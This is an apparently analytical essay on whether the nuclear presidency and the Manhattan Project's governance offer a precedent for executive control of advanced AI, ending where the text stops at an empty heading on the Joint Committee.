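# What the nuclear presidency implies for executive control of advanced AI

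## Background on the nuclear presidency and on who controls advanced AI

The nuclear presidency is the arrangement, which took shape after 1945, under which the president of the United States alone decides whether the country uses nuclear weapons and can order a launch without anyone else's consent. This power is called sole authority, and official secrecy and a permanent security bureaucracy support its use. The Congressional Research Service treats sole authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while the Federation of American Scientists, in *All the King's Weapons*, traces it largely to policy tradition. The difference matters because a tradition is easier to change than a constitutional power.

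This history comes up often in arguments over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people want a government AI programme modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. Others fear that such a programme, or the emergency that prompted it, would give one person control of a technology as consequential as the bomb. Both camps tend to assume they know why nuclear weapons concentrated power in the presidency, but writers on the subject have disagreed for fifty years about the reason.

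### Three accounts of presidential power, and the reply to them

The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., once an aide to President Kennedy, popularized the phrase "the imperial presidency" with his 1973 book of that name. He argued that the Constitution intends a strong president under equally strong checks, and that foreign crises upset the balance. In a later New Republic essay, *The Imperial Temptation*, he explained that Congress and the courts trust their own information on domestic matters but doubt it on foreign ones, so they leave foreign decisions to the president. Earlier wars had also strengthened the president, but Congress recovered its power in peacetime. It regained so much after the Civil War that Woodrow Wilson, then a professor, described the era as one of "congressional government". After Pearl Harbor the sense of crisis persisted, and the president kept his wartime powers.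 Schlesinger had already called the imperial presidency a product of "wars abroad" in *Dealing With an Out-of-Control President* (1973), and the bomb is a contributing cause in his account but not the main one.

Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, became the pattern for later presidential action, and that sole control of the bomb then enlarged the president's other powers. In the transcript of a talk on the book, Wills and Myers (2010), *Bomb Power*, Wills illustrates this with the Korean War. He says Congress would have authorised the war at once, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson told President Truman not to ask, because asking would weaken the president's claim to act in an instant. Acheson was applying an argument about the speed of nuclear war to a conventional war.

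Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor who wrote *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), argues that the problem is the weapon itself. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), a profile of Scarry, explains her term "out-of-ratio" weapons, which a very small number of people can use to kill a very large number. The Constitution limited war in two ways: Congress had to declare it, and enough citizens had to be willing to fight it. As examples of the second limit, Scarry cites the 250,000 soldiers who deserted the Confederate army and Winston Churchill's complaint after the First World War that the soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia. A launch order requires neither a declaration by Congress nor citizens willing to fight. In her Los Angeles Times op-ed *North Korea's new law is far from the only nuclear threat* (2022), Scarry wrote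 that one person can now deliver, with a single weapon, force that once required hundreds of thousands of consenting soldiers. She concludes that a country has to choose between nuclear weapons and democracy.

The main reply is that presidential war power also grew for other reasons. Coffey (2011), a historian who had worked at the Pentagon and the State Department, accused Wills of assuming that whatever came after the bomb came because of it. Jefferson stretched the Constitution to buy Louisiana in 1803, and the Civil War, two world wars and the Great Depression did more than any weapon to build a powerful presidency. Stephen Holmes, reviewing the same book in the London Review of Books, shared much of Wills's alarm but objected on similar grounds. He argued that the executive's hold on the economy grew during the Depression, before anyone had conceived of the bomb, and that the collapse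 of the European empires gave the United States a world role that enlarged the presidency further. Holmes also thinks Wills underrates party politics. He says Kennedy escalated the Cuban missile crisis partly because he feared that Republicans in Congress would call him an appeaser, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bomb had freed him from Congress. A writer in The New York Review of Books pointed to another cause, the growth of the military forces at the president's disposal after the Second World War.

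These replies seriously weaken the broad claim that the bomb made the modern presidency, but they do much less to weaken the narrow claim that it gave presidents sole authority over one kind of war. Coffey also, perhaps unintentionally, suggests how the two claims connect. He quotes Alexander Hamilton, who argued in the 1780s that a single executive suits the conduct of war because it can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". The need for secrecy and speed therefore favoured the president long before 1945. Nuclear weapons made that need extreme, the stakes were enormous, and the government owned all the weapons from the start.

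### Four features that move power to an executive

Speed, secrecy, catastrophic stakes and state monopoly all recur in arguments about AI. Each shifts power in a different way, so a case for or against executive control of AI has to address them separately.

The argument from speed is that a decision has to come sooner than a legislature or a court can act. A missile from Russian territory could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts whom the Congressional Research Service cites give the president less than 10 minutes to decide on a response. Congress cannot meet and vote in that time, so the power goes to somebody who is always on duty. But the president's sole authority also covers a first strike, with no incoming missile and no deadline, which the argument from speed does not justify. A shortage of time can also shift power from the president to subordinates, as when Eisenhower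 gave certain commanders permission to launch if he was unavailable, a practice known as predelegation.

Under secrecy, only people the executive has cleared can see the information behind a decision, so officials can dismiss outsiders' objections as uninformed. Wills gives an example in the Wills and Myers transcript. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Admiral Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that sanctions on Iraq should have more time. The next day, by Wills's account, Secretary of State James Baker told the same committee that Crowe's opinion was worthless because he no longer had clearance to read the cables. If officials can dismiss a retired admiral this way, an ordinary citizen has little chance of persuading them. *In the United States, Just 1 Person Has the Power to Kill* (Scarry, 2017) describes officials' silence about nuclear policy as a form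 of social control.

US law took nuclear secrecy unusually far. In 1946 Congress created a legal category, Restricted Data, that makes information on nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists ("born secret"), whoever produces it. Secrecy can also weaken a president, because it shifts power to whoever holds the information, who is not always the president. In a review for the London Review of Books, Holmes recalls that Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, kept the plan from the agency's own experts, and that agencies have at times withheld security information from the president.

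Stakes are catastrophic when one decision or mistake could kill people on an irreparable scale. Leaders then want as few people as possible to be able to make the decision. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains sole authority partly as a guard against rogue commanders and against errors in missile silos, submarines and bombers. That is a reason to keep the decision from officers in the field but not from Congress, since requiring a second official to agree with the president would stop a rogue commander just as well. In the nuclear case, the stakes explain why the decision is made at the top, and the need for speed explains why only one person makes it. Scarry's point about soldiers also applies here, because a weapon this destructive needs few people to use it, and so few people can refuse.

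Under a state monopoly, the government owns the technology and controls the work on it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, owned and ran the US nuclear programme from 1947 to 1975. A monopoly leaves no private owner who could refuse the government's terms or hire dissenting scientists. The agency's leaders direct the technology, and federal agencies belong to the executive branch. Congress kept a share of control through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), a committee of both houses that oversaw the programme from 1946 to 1977. How much a monopoly strengthens the president therefore depends on how much control Congress keeps.

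### Who makes and holds advanced AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a company runs enormous amounts of text, code and other material through a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the material well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. All this training takes a great deal of compute, meaning computing hardware and time. It produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has that file and enough computers can run the model without repeating the training.

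As of December 2026, private companies control the most advanced AI models. The strongest models available to the public come from three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they have not released. These firms do not publish the weights of their best models and instead give customers access over the internet. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leaders. More than a billion people now use AI.

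Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that since the 1970s computing production has stayed concentrated because scale is expensive, while use has spread quickly. He compares AI to nuclear technology because both could cause irreversible harm, but he stresses that fission requires rare materials and complex facilities, whereas models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. The early nuclear programme did not combine private ownership with mass use in this way.

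Much of the debate over control concerns more capable future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best people in every field. Supporters of a national AGI project propose that a government direct or own the development of AGI. Government ownership would bring the United States much closer to the state monopoly of the AEC years.

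Without such a project, the US executive has to act on companies that own their models, and it has several legal tools for this. Some are emergency powers, which let the executive act in a crisis without the usual procedure. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president regulate foreign economic transactions after declaring an emergency. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which requires it to seek a licence for a named export. The Pentagon can exclude a supplier from defence contracts by designating it a supply chain risk, a finding that it endangers national security.

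### What an argument from analogy has to show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form of an argument from analogy. A source case resembles a target case in certain known respects and has some further feature. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. Here the source is nuclear weapons, the target is AI, and the further feature is control by one person.

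An argument by analogy is not good just because the things compared have many resemblances. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relations "has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is congruent with", applied to line segments, have the same logical structure. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody should infer that congruent line segments do too, because the shared structure has nothing to do with why swans flock.

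The philosopher Mary Hesse offered a stricter standard. Two of her conditions bear on AI. The known similarities must be causally connected to the feature that the argument transfers, and the target must not lack any essential part of the source's causal story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers the causal condition too strict in general, because mathematicians argue by analogy without causes, and because Benjamin Franklin had little more than a list of properties that lightning shared with electricity when he correctly guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning. The condition seems right for institutions, since somebody who predicts that AI will concentrate power because nuclear weapons did is making a claim about causes.

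Speed is a better basis for comparing presidential control of nuclear weapons and advanced AI than the often-mentioned fact that both technologies have civilian and military uses. Aircraft also have both uses, and no president has sole authority over aviation, so dual use implies nothing about presidential control. A ten-minute deadline, however, is a known reason for leaving a decision to one person. The analogy holds on this point only if decisions about AI have the same kind of deadline.

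If critics of Wills's book are right that wars and the Depression built most of the modern presidency, then even a close match between AI and the bomb would not justify predicting that executive power will grow generally. But a president could also gain control over AI by a route that has no nuclear precedent, so showing that the analogy fails would not rule out that danger.

### The nuclear analogy in AI governance research

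In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) of Uppsala University reviewed how scholars have used the analogy. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work, then followed up the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations, which left 43 works.

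Research comparing AI with nuclear technology falls into four areas. Some studies cover the first years of nuclear technology, including the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Work on security strategy adapts ideas such as deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues turn mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure discourages any state from seizing a lead in superintelligence. A large group of studies discusses international institutions, mainly whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of these authors stress how badly the model fits. The newest work looks at domestic safety regulation and borrows from nuclear regulators and liability law.

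Hatz reports the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology, and software is hard to detect. Private firms lead AI development, whereas states led the early nuclear programme, and governments do not agree about AI's risks as they did about nuclear risks after Hiroshima. She answers that the comparison is still useful. It gives analysts a vocabulary for strategic competition and helps them avoid policies that failed, or that worked only because of something peculiar to nuclear technology. It also makes radical proposals easier to take seriously, since statesmen once seriously discussed giving up national control of atomic energy. She concludes that the comparison remains contested but is worth pursuing, especially because policymakers already rely on it.

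That conclusion is reasonable, though her selection rules favour it. A scholar who thought the nuclear comparison worthless would rarely write a paper that drew AI recommendations from it. The uses Hatz defends are also less demanding than a forecast. An analyst can borrow the word "deterrence" without showing that AI shares the causes of nuclear deterrence, but a claim that AI will produce its own version of sole authority has to pass something like Hesse's test. Hatz's four areas also leave out the question that occupied Schlesinger, Wills and Scarry, which is who inside a government decides and who can stop that person. Three of the areas deal mostly with new technologies and relations between states, and the domestic one deals with safety regulators and liability for accidents.

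## How the Manhattan Project was governed, 1941–1946

A handful of people controlled the Manhattan Project, years before a president might have had only ten minutes to answer a missile attack. President Franklin Roosevelt chose them on 9 October 1941, two months before the United States entered the Second World War. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development, had told him and Vice President Henry Wallace that British scientists thought a uranium bomb feasible. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt told Bush to move quickly on research but to get his permission before starting production, and said he could find a way to pay for it.

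### The chain of decision

At the same meeting Roosevelt restricted discussion of policy to himself and five advisers, who became known as the Top Policy Group: Wallace, Bush, Bush's deputy James Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. The physicist Cameron Reed reports that Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the AEC's official historians, saw this meeting as the fundamental decision to proceed. On his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein gives more weight to Roosevelt's approval of a production programme in mid-1942, because several countries had research programmes but only the United States moved from research to production. The 1942 approval better explains why the country had a bomb by 1945, but the October meeting settled who could take part in the decisions, and Roosevelt left out Congress and nearly all of his cabinet.

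Roosevelt kept diplomacy for himself. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account the government released in August 1945, reports that a policy meeting in December 1941 left international relations to the president and made Bush responsible only for technical liaison. Roosevelt put very little in writing. In January 1942 he returned one of Bush's reports with a handwritten "OK" and the advice that Bush keep it in his own safe.

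The Army joined the project in 1942 because the work needed military security and people who could build enormous plants. In June the policy group recommended a great expansion, with the Army's Corps of Engineers in charge of construction, and Roosevelt agreed. In September Stimson picked Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, to run the programme. A meeting in Stimson's office on 23 September also set up a Military Policy Committee, with Bush as chairman, Conant as his alternate, and one member each from the Army and Navy besides Groves. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942) describes the committee's remit as covering every phase of development and manufacture, as well as the plans for using the bombs.

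Groves ran the project under this committee. Within two days of his appointment, he moved to acquire the Tennessee site that became Oak Ridge and secured a higher priority rating, which determined how soon a wartime project got scarce materials. He left Oak Ridge and general administration largely to his deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and dealt directly with Los Alamos, the bomb-design laboratory in New Mexico. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), Groves presents this as a principle of "always keeping authority and responsibility together".

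In practice, Groves also controlled much of what his superiors knew. When the committee asked Roosevelt in December 1942 to approve full-scale plants, Groves drafted the request. Marshall and Stimson carried later reports to the president by hand, and the papers then went back to Groves so that there would be a single file. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) describes this as a security measure. It was, but it also meant that the president had to rely on the memory and files of the officer whose work he was supposed to judge.

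### How officials hid the money

Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein, who quotes the remark in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, explains that the early research money came from special funds at the president's discretion. Those funds could not cover factories. By December 1942 the committee estimated the whole programme at $400 million, of which the Chief of Engineers had found $85 million in his construction budget. The committee asked Roosevelt to let him sign contracts for more money than he had and to request at least $315 million from Congress early in 1943, so the War Department would commit the government before going to Congress.

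*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes how Congress was funding the project by the end of the war. The money ran through two ordinary accounts, one belonging to the Corps of Engineers and the other labelled "Expediting Production". When the War Department needed more, Robert Patterson, who was Stimson's under secretary, went with Marshall to a House appropriations subcommittee in closed session, off the record. They said that a secret project, which they described in general terms, explained the large sums. The rest of the House then voted on budget lines that did not reveal the project. In February 1945 Patterson told a subcommittee that the department had spent $1.2 billion and declined to answer several further questions, and he noted no opposition.

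Only seven members of Congress officially knew what the project was for. Stimson told Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin in early 1944. The other four were Senators Alben Barkley, Elmer Thomas, Styles Bridges and Wallace White. Roosevelt approved telling them the "general purposes", in Groves's words, so that the appropriations would pass. The reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, describes getting $800 million through Congress this way as a feat by the leadership. She also repeats Rayburn's story of catching one of the seven talking to a journalist. Rayburn took the journalist aside and told him that a good American would not write about it.

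Many more members of Congress knew that something was going on. Some 120,000 people worked at the sites, and they and their neighbours talked to their representatives about waste and expensive housing. Harry Truman's Senate committee investigating war spending decided to visit the plant at Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House military appropriations subcommittee, was more persistent. In February 1945 he told Patterson and Groves that a member of the committee had a duty to ask what the money was for, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson said that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that Stimson consider letting four carefully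 chosen members tour the main sites.

So Congress kept its power over the budget, and one determined congressman could worry the department. But Engel did not know the project's purpose, so he could not threaten to cut it off without risking blame for damaging the war effort. Secrecy also kept outsiders from questioning the cost, which reached about $2 billion, five times the 1942 estimate. Groves wrote in April 1945 that reasonable estimates had been impossible because the work was so new. That is plausible, since he was building three different production methods at once and expected at least one to fail. A congressional committee might have accepted this explanation, but no committee was given one.

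Truman's case shows that high office did not guarantee knowledge of the project. Wallace had belonged to the policy group as vice president, but Roosevelt did not tell Truman about the bomb when Truman succeeded Wallace in January 1945. Truman became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April, and Stimson told him of the weapon's existence that evening. Groves and Stimson gave him his first full briefing on 25 April, taking him through a 23-page memorandum. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, says the briefing lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. Truman had all of Roosevelt's formal authority over the project but almost none of the knowledge needed to use it. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that Stimson and Marshall approved the order to bomb Japan that summer and that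 he has seen no contemporary evidence that Truman saw it.

### The Quebec Agreement

Britain had more say over the bomb than Congress did. American and British scientists at first exchanged information freely. In late 1942 Bush's committee told the president he could stop the exchange, continue it in full, or share only what the British could use during the war. It preferred the last option. The resulting quarrel ended in August 1943 at Quebec, where Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed an agreement.

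In the Quebec Agreement, the United States and Britain promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. Britain gave up any commercial interest beyond what the president considered fair. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian officials would supervise the work and settle disputes. Roosevelt had thus given a foreign government a veto over the use of an American weapon without signing a treaty, which would have needed the Senate's consent. Congress did not learn of the terms until 1947, after it had passed a law to govern atomic energy.

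A second agreement, in June 1944, created a joint trust with $25 million to buy uranium abroad, and Groves became its chairman. In his memorandum, Groves asserted that the Constitution, court decisions and presidential practice since Washington "clearly established" the president's power to make such an arrangement. This was the executive branch's opinion of its own authority, and secrecy prevented anyone from challenging it. The later uranium agreement with Belgium provided for formal ratification after the fighting ended, which suggests that the officials involved did not think a secret signature was enough to bind the parties permanently.

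Roosevelt sometimes left out his own advisers too, which was easy because policy was restricted to six people, including him. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944), Bush complained that the president had discussed postwar atomic relations with Churchill, at a second Quebec meeting, without any advice from the American group. Bush thought Roosevelt had considered the matter "only part way through". *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), written three days earlier, records Roosevelt saying that Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff for two years, had only recently received full information on the project.

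### What the companies did and what the government owned

Some recent proposals for a national AGI project describe the Manhattan Project as a set of contracts with industry. Private companies did most of the physical work. Wellerstein calculates that about 80 per cent of the money went to the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and 4 per cent to the laboratory at Los Alamos. DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant and Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant, which used different methods to separate the uranium needed for a bomb.

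The companies also influenced technical choices. In November 1942 a committee of engineers reviewed all the production methods and recommended which to build. Three of the four engineers who took part came from DuPont. The committee advised the government to hire experienced operating firms and give them "full responsibility and corresponding authority" for progress.

But the contracts were unusual. The government paid the companies' costs plus a fixed fee. DuPont, which critics in the 1930s had accused of profiteering from the First World War, asked for a fee of one dollar and gave up any claim to patents. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide took more usual fees. The government also carried the risk. Bush's committee wanted it to cover all losses, lawsuits, injuries and deaths arising from the work, "from any cause whatsoever", partly because claims for radiation injury might arrive years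 later and be hard to disprove. The committee also mentioned a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area, a risk no company could insure itself against.

In return, the government kept almost everything of lasting value. It owned the land, the plants and the towns where the workers lived. Scientists under contract to Bush's office assigned the government the rights to their inventions, and the patent office kept important applications secret. By 1945 the American and British governments expected to have exclusive control of nearly all the essential patents. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over the same reactors. The companies had some bargaining power because they could refuse the work or leave it, and DuPont's skills would have been hard to replace in 1943. But no company could take the technology with it, sell the product to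 another customer or set conditions on how the Army used it. The phrase "contracts with industry" accurately describes who did the work but omits the government's ownership of the result.

### Compartmentalisation and the Soviet spies

Groves's main security method was compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information the job required. His memoir says that everyone on the project thoroughly understood his own part, and "nothing more". Most of the workforce did not know that they were making a bomb. Officials avoided words such as "plutonium" and "atomic" outside the project, and the voluntary press censorship code also banned them. The secrecy extended high into the military. According to the official U.S. Army account of the decision to use the bomb, atomic weapons never entered the strategic planners' deliberations.

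Aftergood (2014), a specialist in government secrecy, reports that the project nevertheless gave rise to more than 1,500 leak investigations. Soviet intelligence obtained far more than the leakers disclosed. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British scientists after the Quebec Agreement, worked at Los Alamos and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, also gave the Soviets information on the design. Groves assured Stimson in April 1945 that Army intelligence and the FBI had "carefully watched" Soviet efforts to learn about the project, but they had detected only some of those efforts and missed the most important ones.

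Compartmentalisation limits what people at the edge of a project can give away, but it does little against someone at the centre. Los Alamos had to be an exception because physicists designing a single device needed to discuss all of it, and Fuchs was authorised to see the information he stole. Wellerstein adds that Germany and Japan's ignorance owed much to their weak intelligence services in the United States, so it is poor evidence that the system worked. The system's effect on American politics was more certain, since Stalin's government knew more about the bomb than Truman did while he was vice president.

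Secrecy may still have been useful. It probably delayed public discussion that would have shown every foreign government how seriously the Americans took the bomb, and no one can know how much faster the Soviet programme would have moved with open publication. But secrecy most reliably excluded the people with a constitutional role in checking the executive.

### The scientists who tried to influence the bomb's use

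Stimson created an Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on atomic policy until Congress could set up a permanent body. He chaired it, and its members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, who represented Truman. A scientific panel of four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised the committee. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, and against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

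Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wanted a different policy. The Franck Report, which a group under the physicist James Franck completed on 11 June, argued that if the United States used the bomb in a surprise attack, it would lose the trust it needed for an international agreement and start an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island. Five days later the scientific panel answered that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to look into uranium in 1939, organised a petition to Truman, which some seventy Chicago scientists signed. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and to weigh the moral responsibilities even then.

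Szilard sent the petition through official channels, which led to Groves. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still at the Allied conference in Potsdam, Germany, and Truman never saw it. The signatories could not publish their views without breaking security rules, and they could not appeal to a committee of Congress because none officially knew of the bomb. The Interim Committee could only advise, and Stimson had chosen its members. One member, Ralph Bard, the Navy's under secretary, wrote in late June that Japan should have some warning before an attack, but the plans did not change.

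A formal channel might not have changed the outcome. The scientists disagreed among themselves, and the panel that rejected a demonstration included some of the best-informed people in the country. But nobody outside the chain of command could consider an appeal from the losing side or make the president hear both arguments.

### Wartime causes and technical causes

The project was rushed because of the war. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones 1985), describes what people at the time believed was a desperate race with Germany, and Bush's committee thought in 1942 that the Germans might be up to a year ahead. That fear led Groves to build three kinds of plant before any had been shown to work and to commit money before Congress had voted it. The war also provided priority ratings, press censorship, a military budget large enough to hide $2 billion, and legislators who usually accepted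 the War Department's word. By April 1945 Groves could report that Germany could no longer use a bomb and that Japan had no prospect of making one. The secrecy continued anyway, but the country was still at war and officials now wanted to keep their lead.

Government ownership had more to do with the technology. The known rich deposits of uranium lay in a few places, so two governments could try to buy up the supply. A bomb needs a minimum quantity of material to explode, and making that much took factories that no company would have built for itself. Because radiation was dangerous, the work needed remote sites and a guarantee against losses that only a government could give. Bush's committee also recognized in 1942 that any uranium reactor generating power would produce plutonium, a likely explosive, and concluded that atomic power must always remain under close government control. These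 are strong reasons for public ownership in peacetime as well, but they are not reasons for Congress to know nothing, since legislators can oversee a government factory without learning how to make what it produces.

The project's secrecy came partly from the nature of the weapon and partly from the war. Bomb designs would have been useful to a rival in peace or war, but hiding the project's existence and cost from Congress depended on wartime deference and could not continue after Hiroshima. Groves remained in charge of the plants until the Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947. By then Congress had debated atomic energy openly for the first time. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it kept government ownership and much of the secrecy, and created a permanent congressional committee to oversee both.

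## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the Joint Committee of Congress

In the summer of 1945, two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted the first detailed plan for governing atomic energy in peacetime, a bill modeled on the Manhattan Project. A part-time commission would own the plants and run its own security, while a powerful administrator, who could be a serving military officer, would run daily operations. Royall and Marbury wanted experts in charge with as little political interference as possible, so they gave the commissioners indefinite terms and limited the president's power to dismiss them. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October 1945 at the Truman administration's request.

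### The scientists' campaign and the McMahon bill

The War Department expected its friends on the military affairs committees of both houses to pass the May–Johnson bill quickly. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected. They had accepted military control of research during the war but wanted free scientific exchange to resume. They particularly disliked the bill's penalty of ten years in prison for security violations, according to Atomic Archive. Other leading physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, found the bill acceptable.

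That summer the Chicago petition had gone no further than Stimson's office, but now the scientists could testify, write to Congress and talk to reporters. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some spoke of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, delayed the bill, and several senators argued that sending it to the Military Affairs Committee would imply that atomic energy was only for war.

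Truman then privately withdrew his support for the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of how Congress oversaw atomic energy, attributes this to a fear that the bill gave the military too much power at the president's expense. The White House particularly disliked the limits on the president's power to dismiss the administrator and commissioners. The public debate was about civilian versus military control, but the administration also wanted to preserve the president's authority over the civilian officials.

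Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, had meanwhile persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired. The committee began hearings on 27 November, and on 20 December he introduced a rival bill with full-time commissioners whom the president could remove. In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, Truman (1946) praised the hearings for giving the public a clearer view of the problem. Groves opposed the bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small. He wanted the armed forces, not civilians, to hold the weapons.

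McMahon's first draft was liberal about sharing scientific information. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Groves told a closed session of the committee that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed information about the project to Soviet agents. Senators rewrote the section "Dissemination of Information" and renamed it "Control of Information". Vandenberg added a committee of officers to advise the commission on military matters.

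The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June. In the House, members worried about atomic secrets and about a government agency shutting private business out of the new industry. Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican, said many members disliked the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared for national security without it. The House passed a version with one military representative on the commission but, Time reported, gave way to the Senate in conference. Truman signed the Act on 1 August. The physicist Wendell Furry, who had represented an association of Cambridge scientists in Washington, called the legislation "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

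### What the government owned, and who directed it

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the government's wartime monopoly permanent. Section 4 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough fissionable material (enriched uranium or plutonium) for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private firms could still run these plants under contract, as DuPont had at Hanford, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission. Section 5 gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country. This included material that a private laboratory made with its own money, though the government would pay compensation for it. The commission could lend material to researchers and hospitals, but never enough for a weapon.

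The Act also required a licence to transfer more than trivial amounts of uranium ore once it had been mined. Section 11 abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or weapons, and anyone who made such an invention had to report it to the commission. Section 7 allowed the commission to license civilian uses, but only after a report on the proposed use had been before Congress for 90 days.

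Five commissioners ran the Atomic Energy Commission. The president nominated them, the Senate confirmed them, and none could hold another job. Their terms were to be staggered after the first two years, and the president could remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules gave the commissioners some independence on civilian matters.

The commission had much less authority over weapons. Section 6 allowed it to make bombs only with the president's "express consent and direction", renewed at least once a year, and the president also set the annual output of fissionable material. He could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, or authorise the forces to make their own. If officers on Vandenberg's liaison committee objected to a commission decision, they could appeal to the secretaries of war and the navy, either of whom could take the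 matter to the president for a final ruling. The Act thus ended the Army's control of the bomb and put the president above both the Army and the commission.

Congress also corrected some wartime practices and kept others. Only a treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement approved by Congress could override the Act, so a president could no longer change the law through a secret agreement like the one made at Quebec. The courts could review the commission's decisions. But section 19 let Congress appropriate money that the commission could account for with only its own certificate, a legal version of the hidden wartime budget.

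### Restricted Data

Section 10 defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the commission decided it could safely publish. Restricted Data was "born secret", whereas other official information becomes secret only when someone in government classifies it.

The Act's penalties were heavier than those the scientists had fought in the May–Johnson bill. Someone who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Someone who disclosed it to help a foreign nation faced up to 20 years in prison, and someone who had "reason to believe" that the data would serve either purpose faced up to 10. As a safeguard, only the attorney general could order a prosecution. Contractors had to keep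 employees away from Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty".

The section also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. That shut out Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and believed it had been promised continued cooperation. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. He may have been partly polite to a guest, but his remark suggests that Congress might have legislated differently if the agreement had not been kept secret from it.

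### How the Joint Committee gained its power

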